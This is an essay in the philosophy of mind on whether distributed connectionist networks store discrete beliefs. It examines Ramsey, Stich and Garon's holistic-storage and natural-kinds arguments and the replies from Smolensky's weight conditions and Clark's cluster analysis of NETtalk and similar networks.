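A more specific proposal identified the belief that dogs have fur with the activation pattern that the statement produces in the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues credited several people with this idea, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins. Since Network A has four hidden units, the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) is a point in a four-dimensional space. If each proposition has its own point, that point could be its discrete encoding.

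They rejected this proposal because an activation pattern lasts only until the next input and a network has only one at a time, whereas a belief persists alongside many others. This objection is decisive against the proposal as an account of stored belief.

Two propositions can also share a point. In the version of Network A with the eight altered weights, "fish have eggs" and "fish have scales" produce exactly the same hidden pattern, although a person could easily believe one without the other. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, noted that hidden patterns change gradually during training, so it is unclear when a pattern begins to represent anything, or whether it represents better as the network becomes more accurate. Ramsey and colleagues had to stop training somewhere, and 0.9 was a sensible threshold, but nobody would say that the network acquired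 a belief when its output rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

In everyday talk, "belief" covers both what somebody is thinking now and what they have believed for years. Philosophers call these occurrent and standing beliefs. Egan saw no reason why both should have the same explanation in a network, since classical models do not explain them in the same way either. The current activation pattern might explain an occurrent belief, and the weights and learning history might explain a standing one. This avoids the objection about duration, but it does not explain what in the weights could be one standing belief among many.

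### Beliefs as dispositions

In reply to Ramsey and colleagues, Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something like the view that a standing belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern when it receives the statement. Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even while it is idle or processing a question about fish, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. It can also have sixteen such dispositions at once. A disposition is a much better candidate for a standing belief because it lasts and goes with a particular proposition.

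Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last, but objected that they are not separately active. Suppose a network reacts to statement p and is also disposed to react in certain ways to q and r. Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to make sense of the claim that the disposition concerning q helped produce the reaction to p while the disposition concerning r did not, or of the reverse claim on another occasion. We need to be able to make such claims about Clouseau, where q is the statement that the train is out of service and r is the statement that the hotel is closed. They concluded that the dispositions are functionally inseparable, because the same weights and biases are responsible for all of them.

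This is their best reply, but it conflates two kinds of separateness. The dispositions in Network A do have a common basis. For instance, changing a weight from the thirteenth input unit affects the network's reaction to ten of the sixteen statements. But the change might alter all ten reactions slightly without pushing any output far enough to change an answer. So a shared basis does not by itself stop a network from gaining or losing one answer at a time. The reply is stronger when applied to activity, because a disposition to react to q shows itself when the network receives q, and nothing in the proposal explains what it would be for that disposition to do something when the network receives p.

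Corbí tried to explain this by calling a representation operative when the features of the connections that encode it are active in the processing, and only passively present otherwise. The distinction will often be a matter of degree, depending on how discrete the network is. When Network A processes "dogs have fur", its representation of "cats have fur" is also largely operative, since the two statements share six active input units, while its representation of "fish have scales" is less so. This is a real, measurable difference inside the network, but it comes from the overlap between two input codes, so it is the same every time the network receives "dogs have fur". Clouseau might hear the same story on Monday and Tuesday, but use his belief about the hotel the first time and his belief about the train the second. A feed-forward network with fixed weights always processes the same input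 in the same way, so it cannot vary like this unless its input differs too.

That limitation does not depend on distributed storage. A localist network with fixed weights and no memory of what it has just processed would have it too. Networks whose earlier activity affects their later activity might not have it, whether their storage is localist or distributed. The comparison between Monday and Tuesday is therefore a reason to doubt that Network A is a good model of Clouseau, but not a reason to think that distributed storage causes the limitation.

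### Do toy networks matter?

Ramsey and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were "tiny toys". Daniel Dennett and others doubted that such networks would scale up from fifteen or twenty propositions to a few hundred thousand. That doubt now looks mistaken, because large language models answer questions about far more facts than that. Whether they store those facts in the way the argument requires is a separate question.

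Critics also complained that people can learn one fact at a time. If somebody tells Henry that the keys are in the refrigerator, he remembers it without reviewing everything else he knows about keys and refrigerators. Networks like A and B seem to need extensive retraining to learn a new proposition. Stich later distinguished two interpretations of a network, which helps answer this complaint. On what he called the modest interpretation, only the finished network is supposed to resemble the mind, and training is just a convenient way to program it. On a developmentally realistic interpretation, the training is supposed to resemble human learning too. Stich was sceptical about the second interpretation, but the argument from holistic storage needs only the modest one, so Network A's slow training does not refute the argument.

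But the modest interpretation does not remove the problem entirely. People's memories change while they are using them, and a model of memory should eventually explain how Henry can add one fact in a moment and keep the rest. If he does this by storing new facts separately, at least at first, then a network like A would model only part of his memory, and the rest might contain ordinary beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues' general answer to all these complaints was that their thesis is conditional. This protects them from critics who say only that the brain is different, but it helps less against the complaint that the examples are too simple to support the conditional. The thesis is about a whole class of distributed networks, and A and B are supposed to illustrate why no member of that class could contain beliefs. Network A lacks some abilities, such as combining two stored facts, because it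 is small and has a very limited task. A larger network with distributed storage might have these abilities, and one would have to examine it to find out whether it had discrete beliefs too.

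## The natural kinds argument

Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but many of their weights differ. Ramsey and colleagues based a second argument, the natural kinds argument, on this difference. It compares networks instead of looking for a belief inside one of them. On the common-sense view, people who believe that dogs have fur have something psychologically important in common. Ramsey and colleagues argued that a connectionist who examined many networks that store this fact would find no such common feature.

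### Projectable predicates and natural kinds

The idea of a projectable predicate comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald examined so far is green, which is good evidence that the next one will be green too. Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. But nobody takes this as evidence that emeralds first examined after 2100 will be grue, since they would have to be blue. Both predicates fit the evidence equally well, but only "green" is projectable.

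Natural kinds are classes that support this sort of inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts dogs, water and hurricanes with the class of round and green things. That class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have little else in common. If we learn something new about one of them, we have no reason to expect it of the others.

Members of a natural kind need not share an essence. Many philosophers of science think a loose cluster of causally connected properties is enough. A kind can also depend on human conventions, as marriage does. In many societies, unmarried men still differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and how often they go to prison. So one can't rule out "believes that dogs have fur" as a natural kind just because it is a common-sense category or has no simple definition in terms of neurons.

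Common sense treats belief predicates as projectable. If people who believed their train would be late stayed home longer yesterday, we expect people with the same belief and similar desires to do so tomorrow. Psychologists who used semantic networks relied on the same assumption. In their theories, everyone who remembers a particular fact belongs to one natural kind, however much their minds differ otherwise.

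The argument is about narrow kinds like believing that dogs have fur, not about belief in general. One could be a natural kind without the other. Some philosophers think, for example, that episodic memory, the memory of particular events, is a natural kind but that memory in general is not. Conversely, belief in general could be a natural kind even if believing that dogs have fur is not. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs are usually thought to be unified by their role in producing intentional action, since somebody who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. Different people's beliefs could all have this role even if each person stored the fact about dogs in a completely different way.

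### The premises

We can set out the argument as follows:

1. Common sense treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable predicate, and so treats the people it applies to as a psychological kind.
2. Indefinitely many different networks store the information that dogs have fur equally well.
3. These networks share no projectable feature that one can describe in the language of connectionist theory.
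4. So for connectionist psychology they are not a kind, but a "chaotically disjunctive set".
5. So if connectionist psychology is right about memory, common sense is wrong to treat these people as a psychological kind.

A set of networks is disjunctive if one can describe it only by listing alternative configurations of weights. It is chaotically disjunctive if those alternatives follow no pattern.

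The second premise is easy to accept. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that one could train another network on the seventeen statements, plus or minus a few, and get a system that differs from A and B as much as they differ from each other. The third premise is much harder to establish because it rules out every shared feature that a connectionist could describe. Ramsey and colleagues supported it mainly by noting how different such networks are, but things can differ in many ways and still have something important in common. We would have to look for common features systematically before concluding that there are none.

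These networks also all produce an output near 1 when they receive the code for "dogs have fur". One can describe this obvious shared feature entirely in terms of input and output activations, which are part of the language of connectionist theory. So the third premise is plausible only if this feature doesn't count, perhaps because it is merely the behavior that storing the fact is supposed to explain.

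Ramsey and colleagues credit Jerry Fodor with suggesting this way to make their point. Fodor was certain that beliefs exist, so he would have used it against connectionism. But he had also given the best-known defence of kinds that look disjunctive when described in the terms of a lower-level science. In *Special Sciences* (1974), he observed that people can pay with dollar bills, cheques or strings of wampum (shell beads), and that these transactions have nothing interesting in common physically. Economists can still generalise about them. If the natural kinds argument is sound, there must be some reason why connectionists' failure to find a kind matters more than physicists' failure to find one in payments.

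### How the two arguments come apart

The natural kinds argument is about what different networks have in common, while the argument from holistic storage is about what happens inside a single network. Either argument could succeed even if the other fails.

The natural kinds argument would have most force if everyone's memory used an orderly code, but chance decided which neurons stood for each item in each person. In the hand-built code for athletes, for example, three of six neurons stand for each athlete. There are 20 ways to choose those three, and far more in a memory of realistic size. Each person could gain or lose a single item, and there would be a fact about which items were active at a given moment, so the argument from holistic storage would fail. But two people who stored the same item would usually store it in different neurons, so a list of their active neurons would not show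 what they had in common.

Suppose instead that everyone started life with identical weights and had identical training. Everyone who stored the fact that dogs have fur would then be in the same state, and the natural kinds argument would not apply. But each weight might still help store every fact, and there might be no answer to the question of which stored fact Clouseau used.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes multiple realisation, in which different neural structures carry out the same psychological function, from neural reuse, in which the same brain regions take part in many functions. The natural kinds argument starts from something like multiple realisation, and the argument from holistic storage from something like reuse.

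This affects which replies are relevant. When Stich answered Andy Clark, he put the case for eliminativism in terms of individual efficacy. That version does not compare networks, so finding a feature they all share would not answer it. The counterexample in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* targets the claim that when the nodes and connections encoding one representation are active, every representation they encode is active too. It could refute that claim without affecting the natural kinds argument. Ramsey later moved closer to the critics' view of projectability and revised what he, Stich and Garon had originally said about it.

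### Kinds that look disjunctive one level down

A kind in one science often looks arbitrary in the terms of a more basic science. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan gives the example of the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Egan thought the structure that realises this gene was very unlikely to be theoretically significant in biochemistry, but geneticists can still say that the gene causes the disease. Similarly, a belief could cause behaviour even if the structures that realise it don't appear in any law of connectionist theory.

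Egan was mistaken that biochemists had not yet characterised the gene. In the 1950s Vernon Ingram traced the disease to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin, and biologists later identified the single altered letter of DNA responsible. But her general point survives. The alteration matters because of what the resulting protein does in red blood cells, and nothing in the chemistry of DNA makes it special.

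The example also concerns a single structure, while the natural kinds argument concerns a great variety of them. Beta-thalassaemia, another inherited anaemia, is a closer example. Hundreds of different mutations cause it, and they look miscellaneous if we consider only the DNA sequences. But they all reduce the production of the same haemoglobin chain, so doctors can make useful generalisations about patients who have them. The generalisations are imperfect, since some mutations stop production entirely and others only reduce it.

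Some disjunctive classes do fail to project, however. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim used the example of jade. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions. Suppose somebody tests a generalisation about jade on many samples, all of which happen to be jadeite. The results would support the generalisation for jadeite but not for nephrite. Kim concluded that if pain, say, has very different physical realisations in different creatures, it is like jade, and there are no general laws about it.

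Thalassaemia and jade are both disjunctive, so calling a class disjunctive doesn't settle whether it supports generalisations. It matters whether the members share further effects, and whether they do so for a common reason. To test this on networks, one could train a hundred of them, find out how those that store a given fact respond to damage or new training, and see whether the results hold for the next hundred. Ramsey and colleagues did nothing like this, so it remained open whether "stores the fact that dogs have fur" was more like "has thalassaemia" or "is jade".

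Ramsey and colleagues answered the appeal to multiple realisation differently. Their thesis covers only networks offered as psychological models, which compete with semantic networks at the same explanatory level. If a network only described the computer on which the mind's program runs, it wouldn't matter that a belief looked like a disjunction of different states when described in network terms. But if a kind isn't part of the correct psychology, it can't be defended by pointing out that higher-level sciences have their own kinds. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* rejects this picture and suggests that folk psychology and connectionism are complementary theories, each with its own limitations.

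The reply about levels is reasonable, but it doesn't show as much as Ramsey and colleagues needed. A theory can describe the same thing in more than one way without changing levels in their sense. They themselves gave temperature as an example of successful reduction. Two containers of gas at the same temperature have molecules with completely different positions and velocities. Someone who listed these for each container and compared the lists would find no resemblance, and might call the set of gases at 20 degrees chaotically disjunctive. But the molecules in both containers have the same mean kinetic energy, which one can calculate from the same lists, and physicists have excellent laws about it. Similarly, a network could be a psychological model without every individual weight being a psychological property. The important question is whether some quantity that one can calculate from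 the weights corresponds to belief as mean kinetic energy corresponds to temperature.

Common-sense descriptions of the mind don't have to match scientific ones perfectly either. Corbí points out that some pairs of descriptions correspond systematically, as being a liquid does with having certain molecular properties, while others correspond only approximately because one is vaguer than the other. We should expect an approximate correspondence between common sense and any science of the mind.

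### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky had a particular interest in this argument. In 1988 Stich had told him that if his kind of connectionism succeeded across a broad range of psychological phenomena, its consequences might be much more revolutionary than he suggested. Smolensky replied to the natural kinds argument in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*, which appeared in a 1995 collection on the debate. He thought that connectionist psychology does have projectable predicates for belief, and that they can take the form of conditions on a network's weights. (Clark also looked for something that different networks share, but he looked for it in a statistical analysis of their activation patterns.)

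It is easiest to see how this could work in a network with no hidden layer, where the 16 input units connect directly to the output unit. Let $\mathbf{x}_p$ be the string of digits that encodes the proposition $p$, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights and $b$ the output unit's bias. If we count an output above 0.5 as "true", the network judges $p$ true exactly when

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_p + b > 0$$

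For "dogs have fur", this means that the eight weights from the active input units and the bias must add up to more than zero. (The stricter threshold of 0.9 would only replace the zero with about 2.2.)

Each network of this type is a point in a 17-dimensional weight space. The condition divides that space along a flat boundary, and all the networks that classify the statement as true lie on one side, in a region called a half-space. Two networks in this region may have no weights in common, but the region has a simple structure. If two networks both classify "dogs have fur" as true, so does any network whose weights and bias are the averages of theirs.

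These conditions also support lawlike generalisations. Let $s$ be the total that reaches the output unit for a given statement. Since each total is the sum of a part from the animal, a part from the feature and the bias,

$$s(\text{dogs, legs}) + s(\text{fish, scales}) = s(\text{fish, legs}) + s(\text{dogs, scales})$$

Suppose a network judges that dogs have legs and that fish have scales, and denies that fish have legs. The left side is positive and the first term on the right is not, so the last term must be positive, and the network will judge that dogs have scales. This holds for every network of this design that uses these codes, including those that nobody has trained yet. The third premise is false for this class of networks, because one can predict a new case from what a network has stored without knowing anything else about its weights or how it learned them.

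But this is strange as a law about beliefs. Many people believe that dogs have legs and fish have scales, and deny that fish have legs, without believing that dogs have scales. The law comes from how the network combines its inputs, not from what the statements mean. So a belief-like predicate can be projectable in a connectionist theory without supporting the generalisations that common sense makes about belief. A defender of folk psychology has to find a predicate that supports roughly those generalisations.

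The same equation shows that a network without a hidden layer could not have learned Network A's sixteen statements, which require both totals on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. Ramsey and colleagues therefore needed hidden units, and they could fairly reply that this simple network falls outside the class they were discussing.

### How much of the chaos is notation?

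With four hidden units, there is still a single condition for judging $p$ true. Let $\mathbf{u}_j$ and $b_j$ be the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $v_j$ its weight to the output unit, $c$ the output unit's bias, and $\sigma$ the activation function given earlier, known as the logistic function. The condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{x}_p + b_j) + c > 0$$

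It places one restriction on the network's 73 numbers, but the region now has a curved boundary and is much harder to picture.

One reason is that the same network can appear at many points in weight space. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output, and four units can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways. We can also reverse the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, this turns an activation of 21% into 79%. If we then reverse the sign of the unit's outgoing weight $v_j$ and add the old value of $v_j$ to the output unit's bias, the output stays exactly the same. We can do this to any of the four units, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In general, then, 24 × 16 = 384 different weight settings compute the same function.

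These settings can look very different. Network A's hidden units respond to "dogs have fur" with the activations (21, 75, 73, 12). If we inverted all four units, subtracting each activation from 100, the activations would be (79, 25, 27, 88), and every weight in the network would have the opposite sign. The two networks would give identical answers to every input, though someone comparing their weights might conclude that they had nothing in common.

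The copies also explain why averaging stops working. Averaging Network A with its upside-down copy gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it gives the same answer to every statement and gets some of the sixteen wrong. The region of weight space where networks get all sixteen right therefore has gaps, even between two networks that are the same in every way that matters.

Network A's weights can also vary harmlessly because of how Ramsey and colleagues chose their codes. In the sixteen training statements, the input units always work in neighbouring pairs. The first and second are always on, for example, and the eleventh and twelfth are either both on or both off. So only the sum of the two weights in a pair affects the answers. Across all the pairs, the 17 numbers belonging to each hidden unit matter only through six totals, three for the animals and three for the features. Network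 A has 73 adjustable numbers, but one could work out its answers to all sixteen statements from only 29 numbers, made up of 24 totals for the four hidden units and the five numbers that belong to the output unit.

Backpropagation doesn't remove this extra variety. It changes both weights in a pair by the same amount, because the units they come from always have the same activation, so the difference between the two weights keeps its random initial value. If we trained two copies of Network A from different starting points, many of the differences between their weights would reflect only those random values and have no effect on their outputs for the training statements.

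Comparing raw weights will therefore exaggerate how different two networks are, because at least some of the apparent differences come only from the order and signs of the units. This may explain some of the differences between Networks A and B, but not necessarily all of them. Networks that learn the same statements may also solve the problem in different ways, and then no reordering or sign change will make them match.

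### Explaining an answer or restating it

Explaining a network's judgment by a condition on its weights can seem circular. The explanation is that the network judges "dogs have fur" true because its weights have whatever property makes it do so. The inequality might look like a symbolic version of the explanation Molière mocked, in which doctors say opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

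In the network without a hidden layer, the output unit's total input for a given proposition is the sum of eight weights and a bias, so we can work out how much those numbers would have to change to reverse the answer. If the total is 3, lowering each of the nine numbers by 1/3 would bring it to zero. If the total is 6, each would have to fall by 2/3. Networks with either total would give outputs above 0.9, but the one with a total of 6 could survive more damage or retraining before it lost the proposition. We can't tell this from knowing only that both networks judge the proposition true.

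Still, these predictions are mostly about the same answer under different circumstances. A belief is supposed to explain many different things. Someone who believes that the train will be late may say so, phone a friend, stay at home longer and conclude that a meeting will start without them. Network A only classifies statements, so its stored information can explain little besides its classifications. We would learn more from a network that used the same information for several tasks. If one condition on its weights predicted how it answered questions, drew inferences and chose actions, that condition would have much of the explanatory role that common sense gives to a belief.

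The condition also depends on the network's design, because it contains the particular string of digits that encodes "dogs have fur" and assumes a certain number of units. A network with a different code, or with ten hidden units instead of four, would need a different inequality. Ramsey and colleagues' argument covers every network that stores the information, whatever its design. The only condition these networks all share is that they answer "true" to whatever input encodes the proposition, and that condition uses the notion of encoding a proposition without explaining it in terms of weights. Smolensky's strategy is therefore strongest for networks of similar design. How damaging this is for human beliefs depends on how similar people's brains are in the relevant respects.

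Stich and Ted Warfield answered both Clark and Smolensky in the same collection, in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* Individual efficacy, which was central to Stich's earlier exchange with Clark, is a separate obstacle for any account of this kind. A trained network always satisfies the condition for "dogs have fur", along with the conditions for all its other facts, even when it is idle or processing a question about fish. Suppose Clouseau's memory were such a network. Its weights would satisfy the conditions for both the closed hotel and the cancelled train, however he reached his conclusion about the butler. So a shared condition on weights could defeat the natural kinds argument without settling which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion.

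### From a missing kind to a missing belief

Even if the third premise is true, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Beliefs might exist and still form a bad category for science, as weeds do.

Philosophers still debate belief in these terms. Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach to the Debate*, examines Krzysztof Posłajko's proposal that whether beliefs are real depends on whether belief is a reasonably natural kind. To qualify, the category must be objective and not just conventional, help to explain things causally, and be explainable in terms of more fundamental properties. Hensel thinks this makes the problem look easier than it is. Strict accounts of natural kinds, which require essences, exclude many categories that chemists and biologists use successfully. Looser accounts fit scientific practice better, but they don't separate objective groupings from conventional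 ones, so belief could pass the test without being real in the disputed sense.

Projectability is closer to the looser kind of standard. If Hensel is right, finding a projectable condition on weights would not by itself show that beliefs are real. But a class that failed even this standard would be hard to defend as a scientific category, because nobody could learn about new members by studying old ones.

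This creates a problem for Lycan's defence of belief, which assumes that the word "belief" refers to a natural kind that a mature psychology will describe. If the networks that store a given fact were a chaotic collection, someone who extended the defence to "believes that dogs have fur" could not rely on future psychologists to discover what everyone with that belief has in common. Lycan could still say that belief in general is a kind, since a broad category can be unified even when its narrower divisions are not. He would then have to explain why so many common-sense predictions are correct, even though they depend on what in particular a person believes.

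## Cluster analysis of trained networks as a reply

The third premise of the natural kinds argument is that the networks that store a given fact share no projectable feature that a connectionist could describe. Smolensky looked for such a feature in the weights, while Andy Clark used cluster analysis, a standard statistical method, to look for one in the activation patterns. Researchers had already applied this method to a network that learns to read aloud and found much the same groupings in three versions with completely different weights.

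### How to cluster activation patterns

Cluster analysis sorts items into groups by how similar they are. To apply it to a trained network, one stops the learning, presents the inputs one at a time, and records the activation of every hidden unit. Each input then has a point in activation space, and one can measure how far apart any two points are. Researchers often use the ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean distance. If $h_j(p)$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$ for input $p$, the distance between inputs $p$ and $q$ is

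$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_j \big(h_j(p)-h_j(q)\big)^2}$$

Cluster analysis then joins the two nearest items into a group. It treats this group as a single item and again joins the nearest pair, repeating this until all the items belong to one group.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two tiny networks, each with two hidden units, respond to four speech sounds with these activations, as percentages of the maximum:

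| Sound | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| ee | (80, 20) | (80, 80) |
| oo | (74, 28) | (72, 74) |
| p | (20, 60) | (40, 20) |
| b | (20, 80) | (20, 20) |

In the first network, the nearest pair is ee and oo, which are √(6² + 8²) = 10 apart, so we join them first. Next we join p and b, which are 20 apart. We then need a rule for the distance between the two pairs. Complete linkage uses the two members farthest apart, here ee and b, at about 85. Single linkage uses the two nearest members, here oo and p, at about 63, and other rules use an average. With complete linkage, ee and oo join at a height of 10 in the tree, p and b at 20, and the two pairs at about 85. We say that this network has two clusters, one of vowels and one of consonants, because the gap between 20 and 85 is large. The heights matter as well as the branches, because the method produces a tree from any set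 of points, even random ones.

The second network's activations look different, but all six distances and the tree are the same, because it is the first network with its two hidden units swapped and one of them inverted. Cluster analysis therefore ignores the differences in the order and signs of units that make raw weights look chaotic. It can also show that two networks are similar when they are not rearrangements of each other, or when they have different numbers of hidden units, as long as the same inputs group together in both.

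### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of a language. It receives seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. The other six provide the context it needs to pronounce the "a" in "gave" differently from the "a" in "have". Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for 203 in all. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Training adjusts 18,629 numbers. The version Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed gave the right phoneme 95% of the time on a thousand common words.

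About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few were easy to interpret, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore calculated the average hidden pattern for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and clustered the averages by complete linkage. The resulting tree separated the vowels from the consonants completely. Vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound.

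Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the cluster analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees showed the same hierarchies, with some differences in the details. They could match patterns across groups of units from one network to another, but could not match individual units that did the same job.

The desired outputs already distinguished vowels from consonants, so the split between them is less surprising than it looks. Most of the output units stood for features of how the mouth produces a sound, and the rest marked stress and syllable boundaries, with different marks for vowels and consonants. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, avoided this problem by giving each phoneme its own output unit. He trained this version on 16,000 words, then ran it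 on a thousand words not in the training set and clustered its average hidden patterns for 48 phonemes. Vowels and consonants still separated almost perfectly.

The finer groupings changed, however. This time the vowels grouped by tongue position and the consonants by the letter that usually spells them. Rosenberg had changed the output code, the items clustered, the similarity measure and the linkage rule, so we can't tell which change was responsible. But the result suggests that only the main division is robust, and that anyone comparing the smaller branches of two networks has to analyse both in the same way.

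### Elman's nouns and verbs

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman obtained a similar result for words. He trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. At each step, the network received the new word and a copy of its previous hidden pattern, so that it could use context. The codes for the words were arbitrary, with no information about grammar or meaning. Yet the hidden patterns fell into groups that separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals (summarised in Shea 2003, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*).

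These groups make sense given the task. Nobody could predict exactly which word will follow "woman" or "boy", but the same sorts of verb tend to follow both. A network that treats the two words alike will therefore make better predictions.

### Clark's statistical reply

Clark used results like these against the natural kinds argument in *Connectionist minds* (1990) and later in his book *Associative Engines* (1993). He thought that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level when they compared units and weights. Two networks can differ in every weight and still have the same clustering profile, meaning that their hidden layers group the same inputs in the same way. A psychologist can use this shared profile to put them in one kind without listing all the weight settings that would qualify. It doesn't matter that the profile can only be found after training and with statistics,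 since finding a gas's temperature from the motions of its molecules also takes calculation.

This reply meets the conditions set by the third premise. A clustering profile is a fact about distances between activation patterns, so we can describe it in connectionist terms. It also seems projectable. If three NETtalk networks separate vowels from consonants, we can reasonably expect a fourth to do so.

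Clusters also help to explain how a network handles new inputs. Shea points out that a new input differs from everything in the training set, so a list of the old activation patterns cannot explain why the network gets it right. But the activation pattern it produces often falls into an existing cluster, and the next layer then treats it much as it treats the cluster's other members. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) quotes Clark as writing that a cluster analysis, once somebody has worked out what all its groups mean, is the closest thing connectionists have to a classical "competence theory", which describes what a system knows, as a grammar describes what a speaker knows, without describing the machinery.

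NETtalk is a clear counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues' inference that, because networks differ greatly, they have no relevant feature in common. It is harder to say whether clustering also provides a kind for something as specific as believing that dogs have fur.

### Do clusters last as long as beliefs?

The points in a cluster are activation patterns. Ramsey and colleagues had already argued that these patterns can't be stored beliefs because they don't last, and the same objection might seem to defeat Clark's reply.

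A clustering profile is a lasting disposition of a trained network, not an activation pattern. The network's weights are fixed, and they determine the hidden pattern that each possible input would produce. Even while NETtalk is idle or reading the letter "t", it is disposed to give all the vowels similar hidden patterns. Two networks can therefore share a profile while they are doing different things. The profile probably tolerates small changes in the weights too. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction to every weight in NETtalk, and the network performed almost as well as before, even though the weights had an average size of only 0.8.

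But the disposition belongs to the network as a whole. Henry can forget where his keys are and keep his other beliefs, and Clark's reply doesn't explain what would happen to the tree if he did. The natural kinds argument doesn't require such an explanation, since it is only about what believers have in common, but identifying individual beliefs with clusters would.

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark says it is unrealistic to expect regions of a single network's activation space to encode the familiar contents of beliefs. In his view, when we attribute a belief to someone, we are commenting on a whole body of skills and knowledge, which may depend on many separate networks. This is consistent with his statistical reply but makes it more modest. Clusters would show that networks can belong to the same scientific kind without looking alike, but the kinds found by cluster analysis might not be those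 of common sense.

### From vowels to propositions

NETtalk's clusters group sounds and Elman's group words. These correspond to concepts at best, whereas a belief has a whole proposition as its content.

Shea has a good answer to part of this objection. He thinks a hidden pattern in the vowel cluster represents that the current input is a vowel, not just the concept of a vowel. This is a complete claim and can be false. If a consonant produced a pattern in that cluster, the network would misrepresent it. This also addresses Stich's complaint, in his review of *Associative Engines*, that Clark never explained when, if ever, his networks misrepresent anything.

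Clark uses a similar example from Paul Churchland, a network that classifies objects as mines or rocks. We hesitate to say that it believes it has detected a mine, but Clark thinks this is because the network can do so little else. We would hesitate just as much over a conventional program that could only sort mines from rocks.

However, "this is a vowel" and "this is a mine" are claims about the network's current input. "Dogs have fur" is a general claim, which people believe even when no dogs are around. Believing it also requires concepts that can combine with others, as in "dogs have fleas" and "cats have fur". Shea accepts that his account does not extend to such conceptual representations.

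Network A, which judges statements about dogs, cats and fish, is a better test because its inputs are whole statements. A cluster tree of its hidden patterns for all sixteen statements would include the false ones. "Fish have fleas" has a hidden pattern just as "dogs have fur" does, although the network rejects the first and accepts the second, so being on the tree can't be the same as being believed.

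We might say instead that the network believes the statements in a "true" cluster, if the tree has one. That cluster would contain both "dogs have fur" and "fish have scales", so it would not represent either of them in particular. Only a statement's exact position within the cluster could distinguish it from the others. We have least reason to expect different networks to agree on exact positions, since even the three NETtalk trees differed in their details.

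### Does the network use its clusters?

A researcher draws the cluster tree. The network never computes the distance between two hidden patterns or which cluster a pattern belongs to. A grouping might therefore be real and still play no part in producing the network's answers. It would then be a poor candidate for a belief, since beliefs are supposed to have effects.

Stich pressed Clark on a closely related point in his review. He wanted to know which parts or features of a trained network represent anything, and found that Clark did not address the question systematically. He also mentioned Ramsey's suspicion that talk of representation does no real work in connectionist theories. (Stich had by then written a reply to Clark and Smolensky with Ted Warfield. He cites it for a different doubt, about whether the existence of beliefs really depends on what ordinary people think about beliefs.)

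Some evidence suggests that cluster trees can be misleading about how a network works. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria analysed a relative of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, which had learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words perfectly. The average patterns for its 65 main pairings of letters and sounds clustered sensibly, with the vowels together and most of the consonants together. But some individual words were in the wrong place. The "i" in "pint" clustered with the "i" in "tint", and "give" clustered with "gibe", even though the network pronounced all four correctly. Bullinaria explained that the network does not use distances between patterns. The weights to each output unit pick out a direction in activation space, and the unit responds only to how far a pattern lies along that direction.

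We can work out how much this matters. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the list of weights from the hidden units to one output unit. For two hidden patterns $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}'$, the totals that reach the output unit differ by

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}')$$

The size of this difference is never more than the distance between the two patterns multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{v}$. Patterns that are very close together must therefore have similar effects, but patterns that are far apart can too, if they differ only in ways that don't affect the output unit. In the example with invented numbers, suppose an output unit receives input only from the first network's first hidden unit. It responds identically to p and b, which are 20 apart, and slightly differently to ee and oo, which are only 10 apart.

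Shea defends clusters on the grounds that the next layer responds similarly to nearby patterns whatever its weights are, so a network can make progress towards the right classification by bringing together inputs that need the same answer. This causal role is enough to answer the charge that clusters are just a researcher's way of organising data. But a trained network has particular weights, and its response to two patterns depends on how close they are in the directions those weights pick out. An ordinary cluster tree gives every direction equal importance, so it is only a rough guide to the groups that affect what the network does. Bullinaria did better by plotting hidden patterns along the directions given by the output weights.

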